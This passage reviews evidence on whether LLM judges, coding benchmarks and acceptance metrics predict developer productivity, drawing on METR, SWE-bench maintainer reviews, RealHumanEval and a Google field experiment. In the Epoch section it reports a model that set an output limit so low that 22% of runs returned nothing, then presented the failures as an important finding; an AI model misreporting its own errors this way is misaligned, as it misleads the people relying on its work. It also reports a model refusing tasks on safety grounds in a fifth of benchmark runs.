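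A judge's errors will differ between the models it rates if the errors cluster in certain kinds of answer and some models produce more of those answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found such clusters when it compared ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 language models and eight people. The two groups agreed moderately about overall quality, with a correlation of 0.37, but far less about which cases were hard to rate (0.09). The language models had particular trouble deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, which resembles the difficulty of noticing that neat code does the wrong thing. These were fairly small models rating text, so the figures shouldn't be applied to code, but the same check would be worth making there.

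### Two attempts to get closer to usefulness

Researchers can test whether a judge's verdicts lead to better results, instead of whether the judge agrees with people. Zhang and colleagues did this with medical and scientific questions. They used judges to train small models, pick the best of several answers, and guide revisions, and a larger language model then graded the results. The "downstream utility" in their title means improvement in a model's outputs, and they did not measure anyone's work.

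Their findings still give a reason not to rely on a judge's accuracy alone. With one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings they examined. But the models trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings distinguish between answers that would otherwise tie, which gives the models more information to learn from. Judges were also good at selecting answers. Picking the best of four raised the average grade by 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. A coding tool could use a judge in the same way to choose which patch to show a developer, but these results don't establish whether the developer would then finish sooner.

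In February 2026, METR tried to answer a question much closer to developer utility, by using a judge to estimate how much time people save. Seven of its technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. One model summarised the transcripts, keeping the changes to the code. A second, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. Its prompt told it to exclude failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. The measure was

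time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. If someone was active in 12 such periods, or two hours, and the judge estimated that the same work would take ten hours without AI, the factor would be 10 ÷ 2 = 5.

The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The study's author calls them a soft upper bound on the true gain in productivity, for several reasons:

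- People use AI for things they would otherwise skip. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests.
- The judge probably overestimates the time without AI. It tends to assume that a task succeeded when the user simply leaves, and it can't see that one session repeats work that failed in another. It also imagines a general engineer, while staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish faster.
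- Few people use Claude Code all day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and at normal speed for another four gets 20 hours' work done in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

METR checked the judge against only 34 human estimates, and on average it came within a factor of two or three of them. The human estimates may be unreliable too, since developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues badly misjudged how AI affected their time. METR's author suggests testing the method against a randomised trial.

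An error by a factor of two or three is tolerable for the study, which aimed to tell a tenfold gain from no gain. It seems far too large for choosing between two models that differ by 10%, but some of it might cancel out. If the judge doubles the estimated time for both models, the ratio between them stays the same. The danger is an error that depends on the model, as with models A and B. One model might write twice as much code as another for the same job, and the judge might count the extra code as extra work. For one staff member, the number of lines committed accounted for about 46% of the daily variation in the judge's estimates. That could simply be because bigger jobs need more code, but anyone using this method to compare models would have to rule out the possibility that the judge gives higher estimates to longer code for the same job.

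### The case for judges

LLM judges are popular partly because they can score far more completions than people can. DevBench has 81,000 completions, from nine models making five attempts at each of 1,800 tasks. If a person spent two minutes on each, scoring them all would take 2,700 hours. A tester can also reuse the same judge and prompt when a new model comes out, while a panel of annotators may have different members or standards by then. A judge's individual verdicts vary between runs, but averages over thousands of completions hardly change.

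Some kinds of programming help, such as explanations, can't be checked by running tests. In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to explain its bug fixes in a way developers could follow. They had GPT-4 rate explanations on seven qualities, including conciseness and whether a reader could act on them. They then trained a model to favour explanations that rated highly and came with working code. In a study with 200 developers, beginners preferred the new model's feedback in 71.5% of comparisons. The ratings evidently reflected something people value, but the study did not measure whether anyone repaired code faster.

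There is also a statistical argument that, when two systems are close in quality, an automated score can be a better guide than human ratings to which is ahead. The argument assumes that human ratings are right on average, but an automated score can still be more reliable because it varies much less, even though it is biased. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) makes this argument about older measures of translations and summaries, which predate LLM judges, but the reasoning applies to any automated score.

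Suppose one model is truly 1 point better than another on a 100-point scale. If a panel of raters estimates the difference without bias but with a standard error of 3 points, it will pick the right model about 63% of the time. An automated score that understates the difference by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.3, will be right 99% of the time. If that score were instead biased by 1.5 points in favour of the worse model, with the same standard error, it would be right only about 5% of the time.

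In translation, the bias was often small. Wei and Jia compared 1,324 pairs of translation systems and found that BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference translation, picked the better system as reliably as 600 human judgments per system. They also calculated that detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 10,000 human judgments, even if the annotators judged every sentence correctly. Automated scores did much worse in summarisation, where the best one picked the wrong system in nearly 30% of pairs. Almost all of that error came from bias, which a larger test set would not reduce.

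So the advantage of a steady score depends on how biased it is, which researchers have to establish for each kind of work. The bias also depends on what they want to predict. Wei and Jia defined bias relative to human ratings, but a judge with almost no bias by that definition could still have a large bias relative to developers' time.

The argument could in principle favour judges over experiments with developers, because the experiments are noisy too. Mozannar and colleagues, for instance, could not tell whether people were faster with GPT-3.5 or CodeLlama-34b. A judge whose scores are only slightly biased as a measure of developers' time might well be more reliable than a study of that size at picking the model that makes developers faster. But finding out how large the bias is requires measured results from developers who used several different models, and collecting more ratings cannot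 replace them.

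## Do test-based benchmark scores track accepted work?

Running tests avoids several weaknesses of LLM judges, because the result doesn't depend on how well a model explains its answer or how tidy the code looks. But someone also has to accept a change before it becomes part of a project, and people reject code for reasons that tests don't cover. Researchers have compared test scores with acceptance by asking maintainers to review changes that passed the tests, and by checking whether developers got more work merged with a higher-scoring model.

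### How tests mark a code change

SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it take their problems from the history of public software projects. In each case someone reported an issue, a developer fixed it, and the project merged the fix. The benchmark replays that episode with a model in the developer's place:

1. The evaluators restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
2. The model reads the issue, explores the repository and edits the code.
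3. The evaluators run the tests that came with the original fix, along with older tests that should still pass.
4. The issue counts as resolved only if the change passes all of them.

A model's score on SWE-bench Verified or the harder SWE-Bench Pro is the percentage of issues it resolves. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from 12 projects, and SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public issues.

A pass shows that the code behaves as the original developer's tests require, but not that it follows the project's conventions or leaves untested features intact. Tests can also reject a correct fix, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message.

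Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, gave three models a series of 14 prompts for a program that works out an evolutionary tree from DNA. They tested the programs for correctness and asked volunteer developers to review the code. The reviews revealed problems that the tests could not, especially in whether the code was ready for production.

### Maintainers reviewed changes that had passed

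In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 changes by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). They also reviewed 47 previously merged changes that human developers had written for the same set of issues.

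The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave a reason. The main analysis counted any change that failed the tests as rejected. This assumption seems safe, because maintainers reviewed some of the failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

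One might expect the maintainers to accept all 47 human changes, since their own projects had already done so. They accepted 68%. On average they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being fit to merge, so many of these rejections probably came down to details on which reviewers differ. METR therefore measured the models against the human rate instead of against 100%:

adjusted acceptance = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ share of human changes accepted

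If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes passed the tests.

The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for noise in the reviews, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

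The adjustment may be slightly off. Some maintainers could have recognised a human change from their project's history and accepted it more readily, which would exaggerate the gap. But METR also asked them not to penalise changes without new tests, which probably helped the models. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it's impossible to tell whether the project or that person has higher standards.

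The maintainers rejected changes for three main kinds of reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. Some changes broke other parts of the program. The most serious failures were changes that passed the tests but contained bugs or did not fix the reported problem at all. Even when METR counted a passing change as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussy reviewing can't explain the whole gap.

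This result covers only the models' first attempts. Human developers normally revise a change after review, but the models could not, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. A rejected change might also be useful. If the maintainer only wants a function renamed, the developer who submitted the change may have saved an hour and need only a minute to fix it. The maintainers were reviewing old issues without the automated checks they usually rely on, and the human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Newer models may do better, since the most recent one in the study is now more than a year old.

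Still, the gap means that a model scoring 60% can't be expected to resolve 60% of a project's issues. When Becker and colleagues ran their trial in early 2025, the best models could already pass the tests for 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that the gap makes the slowdown in that trial slightly less surprising.

### Scores can be too high and still rank models correctly

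Tests that overstate two models' success in the same proportion still rank them correctly, as does an LLM judge that is equally accurate on both. For example, if two models pass the tests on 70% and 60% of issues, and maintainers would accept half of each model's passing changes, the acceptance rates are 35% and 30%, and the order is unchanged.

The ranking changes only if maintainers accept a sufficiently different share of each model's passing changes:

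share accepted = share that pass the tests × share of passing changes that maintainers accept

In METR's sample, maintainers reviewed 61 passing changes from GPT-5 and 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude would overtake GPT-5 in accepted changes if maintainers accepted its passing changes at more than about 1.2 times GPT-5's rate (61 ÷ 51). For example, with acceptance rates of 50% for Claude and 40% for GPT-5, Claude would have about 26 accepted changes and GPT-5 about 24. Such a difference is plausible because the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

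The study's time horizon estimates suggest that some rankings did change. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR estimated it twice, judging success once by the tests and once by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Passing changes reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
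|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, test scores and maintainers' decisions rank six in the same order and three in the opposite order. In the remaining pair, the models tie on the maintainers' estimates. GPT-5 ranks second by test score but joint last by the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both, so a team that bought the model with the highest test score would also have bought the maintainers' top model.

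These estimates are too rough to show how well the tests rank models. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take people fairly similar amounts of time, so estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time often requires extrapolating beyond the data. METR treats only the overall difference in level as robust, and says it is not claiming that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The evidence that tests exaggerate progress over time is also weak. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that led the field at release.

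### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, and nobody worked with the models. Hua instead studied what developers merged in their own projects, using an event that forced many of them to change models at the same time.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro compared with Fable 5's 80.0%. Developers did not choose when to switch, so comparing the two models over this period avoids the main weakness of studying voluntary upgrades.

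Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request that names the model. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days, and a comparison group of 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Comparing the Fable 5 users' merge rates with and without the model would not be enough, because something else might have changed at the same time, such as the start of a holiday. A difference-in-differences analysis deals with this by subtracting the change in the comparison group over the same dates:

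effect = (Fable 5 users' rate with access − their rate during the suspension) − (comparison group's rate on the access dates − its rate during the suspension)

Suppose Fable 5 users merged 94% of their pull requests when they had the model and 92% during the suspension, while the comparison group merged 93% and 92%. The effect would be (94 − 92) − (93 − 92) = 1 percentage point.

The study's full equation makes the same comparison for individual pull requests:

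Y<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + β₀P0<sub>it</sub> + β₁P1<sub>it</sub> + β₃P3<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

- Y<sub>it</sub> is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t merged within seven days, and 0 if it did not.
- α<sub>i</sub> accounts for lasting differences between developers, and γ<sub>t</sub> for anything that affected everyone on that day.
- P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from three periods: before the release, the three days of access, and the two weeks after access returned. Each is 1 in its own period and 0 otherwise.
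- ε<sub>it</sub> is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

The suspension is the baseline, so it has no term of its own. β₁ and β₃ measure how much higher the Fable 5 users' merge rate was in each period of access than during the suspension, after adjusting for the comparison group. The estimated effect is their average, (β₁ + β₃) ÷ 2.

The method assumes that, without the suspension, the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel. β₀ is a partial check on this assumption. It compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with zero but also with the groups drifting apart by more than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

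Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 points, with an interval of −1.4 to +4.3. Developers in the group used the model in 82% of their eligible pull requests during the first three days, 1% during the suspension and 27% after access returned, so access raised use by about 54 percentage points on average. Dividing the effect by 0.54 gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5 (−2.6 to +8.0). Of the many alternative analyses, one found a statistically significant gain, of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). That analysis covered all the developers' pull requests, whether or not they named a model, and gave each developer equal weight.

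The table sets the suspension beside the six voluntary upgrades for which Anthropic had published SWE-Bench Pro scores for both models.

| Models compared | Lead on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 (suspension) | 10.8 | +1.4 (−1.4 to +4.3) |
| Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.7 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
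| Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5.5 over Opus 5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | +1.8 (−0.6 to +4.3) |
| Sonnet 5.5 over Sonnet 5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

Hua combined five of the upgrades, leaving out Sonnet 5 because too few of the developers who switched to it contributed to other people's projects. The pooled change was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The upgrade with the largest benchmark gain had one of the largest falls in merging, but chance could explain the differences among the five estimates, so their order means little. A fault in Claude Code affected users in the week after Opus 4.7's release and may have lowered that model's figure.

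### Were the models equally useful?

The merge rate is a poor test of whether a ten-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro helps developers, because a better model had little room to raise it. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch already had about 95% of their pull requests merged within seven days.

The developers also mostly approved their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension analysis, developers merged 95% of their own pull requests, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request merged within half an hour of opening. A merge in these data shows that the developer considered the work finished. The maintainers in METR's study applied a project's standards to someone else's code, and they rejected many changes that passed the tests. If a better model mainly writes cleaner code, the benefit should appear where other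 people review the code, as in the firms where Chen and Stratton found that review was the bottleneck. Hua accepts that the estimates would then be too small.

Some other outcomes had more room to improve. Before the upgrades, about 77% of pull requests merged within an hour, and this share did not change (0.0 points, −1.9 to +1.8). Of the pull requests that ran automated checks such as tests and builds, 19% failed at least one, and this rate did not fall either (+0.3 points, −1.4 to +2.0). These results make it harder to attribute the lack of improvement entirely to the high merge rate. They are some evidence against SWE-Bench Pro as a guide to this kind of work, although a failed check can reflect a project's setup as well as the quality of the code.

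None of these outcomes measures how much time a developer saved. Suppose a developer spends 40 minutes prompting and correcting Opus 4.8 to finish a change, but would need only 30 minutes with Fable 5. If the change would be merged either way, the merge rate is the same for both models, even though using Fable 5 would take a quarter less time.

Developers who save time might complete more pull requests. In the example, a developer who spent all day on such changes could finish a third more of them with Fable 5. Hua compared weekly output around six upgrades and found that developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged than those who did not, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. So an average upgrade probably did not increase output by close to a third, but an increase of up to about 10% is possible. Developers could also have spent the saved time on other work or stopped earlier.

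Hua's explanation is that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do. The study cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic. Most said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. If this explanation is right, SWE-Bench Pro might accurately measure the ability to solve hard problems and still be a poor guide to everyday usefulness. It might become a better guide if developers learned to delegate harder work. Pull request descriptions showed no sign of this in the week after each upgrade, since they were about as long as before and mentioned a similar number of files, but a week is a short time for developers to change how they work.

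The data also cover only a small part of what developers do. About 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code name the model in their description. During the suspension, about 7% of the Fable 5 group's pull requests credited Claude, and Hua could not tell which tool, if any, had helped with the rest. Including all of the group's pull requests gave a similar estimate of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but so few of them named Fable 5 that a real effect would have been hard to detect.

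The suspension offers a hint about which evaluation task predicts better. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which fits the small change in merging more closely than its 10.8-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua warns against crediting Terminal-Bench for this, because in one in five of Fable 5's runs the system refused a request on safety grounds and passed the job to Opus 4.8, which by itself narrowed the gap. The narrower gap would be more realistic if developers ran into the same refusals at work, but a single pair of models cannot show whether the match was more than a coincidence.

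### Equal index scores and unequal work

Models with similar benchmark scores can also perform differently on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On the work tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

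An earlier round in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

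The percentages are the share of a rubric's requirements that the work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these scores don't translate directly into time saved. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%, and someone would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work at that level. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who missed that mistake could lose more time than the rest of the work had saved.

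The index poorly predicted the gap between models on the work tasks in both rounds. In October, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index, but they tied on the work tasks. In November, their successors tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the work tasks. With so few tasks, however, a handful of unusually good or bad results can change the average substantially.

The index also covers much more than programming. When GPT-6 Astra first topped it, by 166 to 164 over Fable 5.1, Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee attributes Astra's overall position to its record score in mathematics. A software index might therefore have predicted the November result better than the general one. Epoch's work tasks also include graphic design and research planning, and a lead in those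 would be of little use to someone who wants a bug fixed.

The 17-point gap is a good reason for a software team not to treat models with equal general scores as interchangeable. It is weaker evidence against test-based coding benchmarks, because Hong and colleagues found that the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The models also worked alone, whereas a developer working with Astra might have noticed the faulty output limit after the first few empty answers and quickly corrected it.

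## What happened when people were assigned different models?

Benchmarks that test a model alone leave out the mistakes a developer would catch and the time a developer would spend explaining the task. Experiments in which people work with the model capture both, but most tested only one model, so they can't show which benchmark score predicts usefulness.

In the web-server experiment by Peng and colleagues, some programmers had GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, and the rest had no AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that access to a coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26% (standard error 10 points). Both studies compared having an AI tool with having none. Any benchmark on which the model does reasonably well would predict an improvement,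 so a positive result supports all of those benchmarks equally. Comparing one trial with another doesn't solve this problem, because trials differ in programmers and tasks as well as in models.

RealHumanEval, a study by Mozannar and colleagues, tested seven models. It lists 12 earlier studies of programmers working with LLMs, each of which tested a single model.

### Seven models and 35 minutes

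The models in RealHumanEval date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far more capable. One group of 39 participants worked without a model. Three groups had autocomplete from CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b or GPT-3.5, and another three could chat with a version of one of those models. A GPT-4o chat group was added later, which makes eight groups, although the paper reports seven. Most groups had 25 to 35 people. About four-fifths of all participants were computer science students, and 11% worked in software development.

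Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many Python tasks as they could in a web-based editor. The researchers wrote 17 tasks and gave each person one of five sets drawn from them. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. Participants could skip a task after ten minutes, but they were not allowed to search the web or paste in text from elsewhere.

The models did not receive the task descriptions. Participants who wanted help from chat had to explain the problem themselves, and the autocomplete models received only the contents of the editor. Mozannar and colleagues did this to imitate real work, where a programmer's intentions are hidden from the model until the programmer types them. HumanEval, by contrast, gives the model a full description of the function it must write.

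Without a model, participants took an average of 400 seconds per task. With the chat and autocomplete arms combined, GPT-3.5 users took 78 seconds less (p = 0.04) and CodeLlama-34b users took 64 seconds less (p = 0.12), while CodeLlama-7b users took 10 seconds more. The models' HumanEval scores follow the same order. No arm with a model completed significantly more tasks than the arm without one, but the session was too short to expect much of a difference. Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average, so cutting the time per task by a fifth would add less than one task.

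In the chat arms, CodeLlama-34b's 19% gain on HumanEval came with 22.8% faster work, but GPT-3.5's further 85% gain came with only 8.3% faster work. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit.

They may be right, but the results are too imprecise to show it. If speed rose in proportion to score, the first comparison would imply that GPT-3.5 users should be 22.8 ÷ 19 × 85 = 102% faster, which is impossible. But the confidence interval for the 22.8% figure extends down to 2.8%. At 2.8%, proportional gains would make GPT-3.5 users about 12.5% faster, which is within the measured interval of −11.2% to 24.6%.

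There is also reason to expect diminishing returns from better models on tasks this short. If a participant spent 300 of the 400 seconds reading the task, explaining it to the model and checking the result, even a perfect model could save at most 100 seconds. If one model already saved 78 seconds, a better one could save at most 22 more, however much higher it scored on HumanEval. The results for GPT-4o users fit this pattern, although these users were not randomly assigned. They took 60 seconds less than people without a model and were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5 chat users. Longer tasks might leave more room for a better model to save time.

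### Which tasks did the models help with?

The 17 tasks were of three kinds. In data manipulation tasks, participants were typically given a table and the result it should be turned into, and had to work out the steps. In editing tasks, they completed or changed existing code, such as a program that manages users' passwords. The rest were algorithmic problems, most of them from HumanEval itself.

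| Kind of task | Change in average time with a model |
|---|---|
| Data manipulation | 26.3% faster |
| Editing and extending code | 17.1% faster |
| Algorithmic problems | 11.4% slower |

Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. If it holds up, the models were least helpful on the kind of problem that HumanEval tests. One possible reason is that these problems need only a short function, which may take a programmer no longer to write than to explain. The researchers also deliberately included some problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve alone.

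This is a reason not to assume that a model saves the most time on the kinds of problems in its benchmark. It does not show that HumanEval is the wrong benchmark for choosing between models, because the split compares having any model with having none. A team choosing a model needs to know whether differences in score match differences in time saved. Scores on short algorithmic problems might rank models correctly for data work, even if nobody should use a model for the algorithmic problems themselves.

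Researchers could estimate how much time each model saves on each kind of task, then check whether HumanEval or a data benchmark such as DS-1000, which inspired the data tasks, better matches the savings on data work. With about 30 people per arm, however, the estimates would be very noisy. Mozannar and colleagues also report the models' scores on a second benchmark, MBPP. Like HumanEval, it consists of short programming problems, and it ranks the three model families in the same order. The measured times therefore give little reason to prefer HumanEval to MBPP, or the reverse.

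### What people accept and what they keep

The study also recorded preference signals. CodeLlama-34b came second on speed but last on every one of them.

| Model | Time per task compared with no model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
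| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

The differences in copying were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models. Still, a company that chose between those two by acceptance, copying or ratings would have picked the one whose users took longer.

Participants' comments suggest why CodeLlama-34b was unpopular. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the other two models. Several people complained about the wait, although it had no significant effect on their performance. In the autocomplete arm, 54% of the comments about CodeLlama-34b mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language.

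Acceptance also depends on when a suggestion appears. The editor offered one whenever a participant stopped typing for two seconds, and participants could request one with a keyboard shortcut. They were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested as one that appeared automatically. Among requested suggestions, CodeLlama-34b seemed to do better than CodeLlama-7b, the reverse of the overall result. So a low acceptance rate can mean the tool interrupts people at the wrong moment, even if the model writes useful code.

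The share of accepted suggestions that stayed in the code matched programmers' speed better than the acceptance rate did. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the participant's code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Acceptance is probably the weaker measure because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it.

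Persistence also has a weakness, because it covers only the suggestions that people accept. Of every 100 suggestions from each model, participants accepted about five from CodeLlama-34b and nine from CodeLlama-7b. Even if all five from CodeLlama-34b survived, CodeLlama-7b would leave at least as many in the code if at least five of its nine did. The models could therefore rank differently by number of surviving suggestions than by survival rate.

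An earlier study of code completion, from 2022, seems to show the opposite. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), it found that acceptance was a better predictor than persistence of how productive developers felt. That feeling can be mistaken, since the developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues felt faster when they were slower. Acceptance may therefore be a good guide to whether people enjoy using a tool but not to how much time it saves.

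### Similar scores, different results at Google

A much larger experiment, at Google in September 2025, also found that acceptance did not reflect most of the difference between two models. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the company trained further on its own code and engineering records. The researchers randomly gave 29,000 developers either this model or the ordinary one, without telling them which, and compared seven working days of use.

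Developers with Gemini for Google accepted 4.5% more of the model's lines, and 16.8% more of the code they accepted survived into the version they submitted. If the two rates multiply, about 22% more of the model's lines reached a submitted change (1.045 × 1.168 ≈ 1.22). Developers also submitted 11–14% more changes made with the agent, and the average number of iterations per turn fell by 23%.

Differences this large were hard to predict from the benchmark scores. Gemini for Google scored 1.05 times as high as the ordinary model on SWE-bench Verified. The ratio was also 1.05 on an internal benchmark of tasks that represent the daily work of Google's engineers, so using tasks closer to their work did not make the gap in scores more informative. Hua found no significant change in merging after upgrades that raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 5 to 18 points. The outcomes in these studies are too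 different to compare directly, but together they make it unlikely that each benchmark point brings a fixed benefit.

In the Google experiment, Gemini for Google scored higher on seven of nine coding benchmark results. The ordinary model scored higher on a test of producing unit tests or judging code with them, and on one that required edits in a strict format. If survival of code is the right outcome to measure, those two benchmarks favoured the wrong model. But with only one pair of models, a benchmark can favour the wrong one by chance.

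The experiment may also have exaggerated the difference. Some developers with the ordinary model complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get Gemini for Google back. They had evidently used it before, so part of the gap could reflect a week of adjusting to an unfamiliar model. Kini and colleagues also did not measure how much human time a finished task took. Developers might keep more code because it is better or because they check it less.

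### Thirteen models, but no developers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested nearly twice as many models as RealHumanEval did. Its participants were over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, so a software team can't use the results to decide which model to buy. It is still relevant because it tested enough models to compare people's results across a range of model abilities, and because it measured how well the models did some of the same tasks on their own.

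Merali randomly assigned each participant to use one of 13 models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one task, a manager had to use two International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on opening a textile factory in Greece. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it received at least a 5.

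Each year of model progress was associated with about 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). This figure partly reflects the benefit of having any AI, because the calculation included people without it. Merali treated them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Even if every model, old or new, saved exactly 10%, the fitted line would slope downwards, because the people without AI would be at the start of the timeline with the longest times.

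Merali also compared models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, among only the people who used AI. Ten times as much compute was associated with about 6% less time (p ≈ 0.31). The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 16% less time to 6% more. The experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence about differences between models than the 8% figure suggests.

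The choice of average also affected the results. Before adjustment for profession and task, people with AI took 6% less time on average, not a significant difference, but their average base pay per minute was 50% higher. Base pay for acceptable work was fixed, so pay per minute depended only on time. Averaging pay per minute gives a lot of weight to a few very fast people. If two people each take 20 minutes, both earn $0.75 a minute. If one takes five minutes and the other takes 35, the average time is still 20 minutes, but average pay per minute rises to $1.71. Researchers comparing coding models could likewise reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they averaged hours per task or tasks per hour.

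On tasks that required analysis and writing but no outside tools, Merali also compared the quality of people's work with that of answers the models produced alone, grading both by the same criteria. Ten times as much training compute raised the models' own grades by about half a point, and the best models averaged about 6. People working without AI averaged 3.5, while people working with AI averaged about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong (p ≈ 0.85 for any trend). People therefore improved on the weaker models' answers but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone.

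The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. For people with AI, the estimated effect of ten times more compute was −0.03 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.33 to +0.27. That interval excludes the half-point gain that the models made alone.

The models' own grades were close to an ideal benchmark, since they came from the same tasks and criteria as the human work, but they did not predict the quality of what people produced with the models. So even if a company built a benchmark from its own backlog of programming tasks and graded it perfectly, the scores might not predict how well its developers would do with each model.

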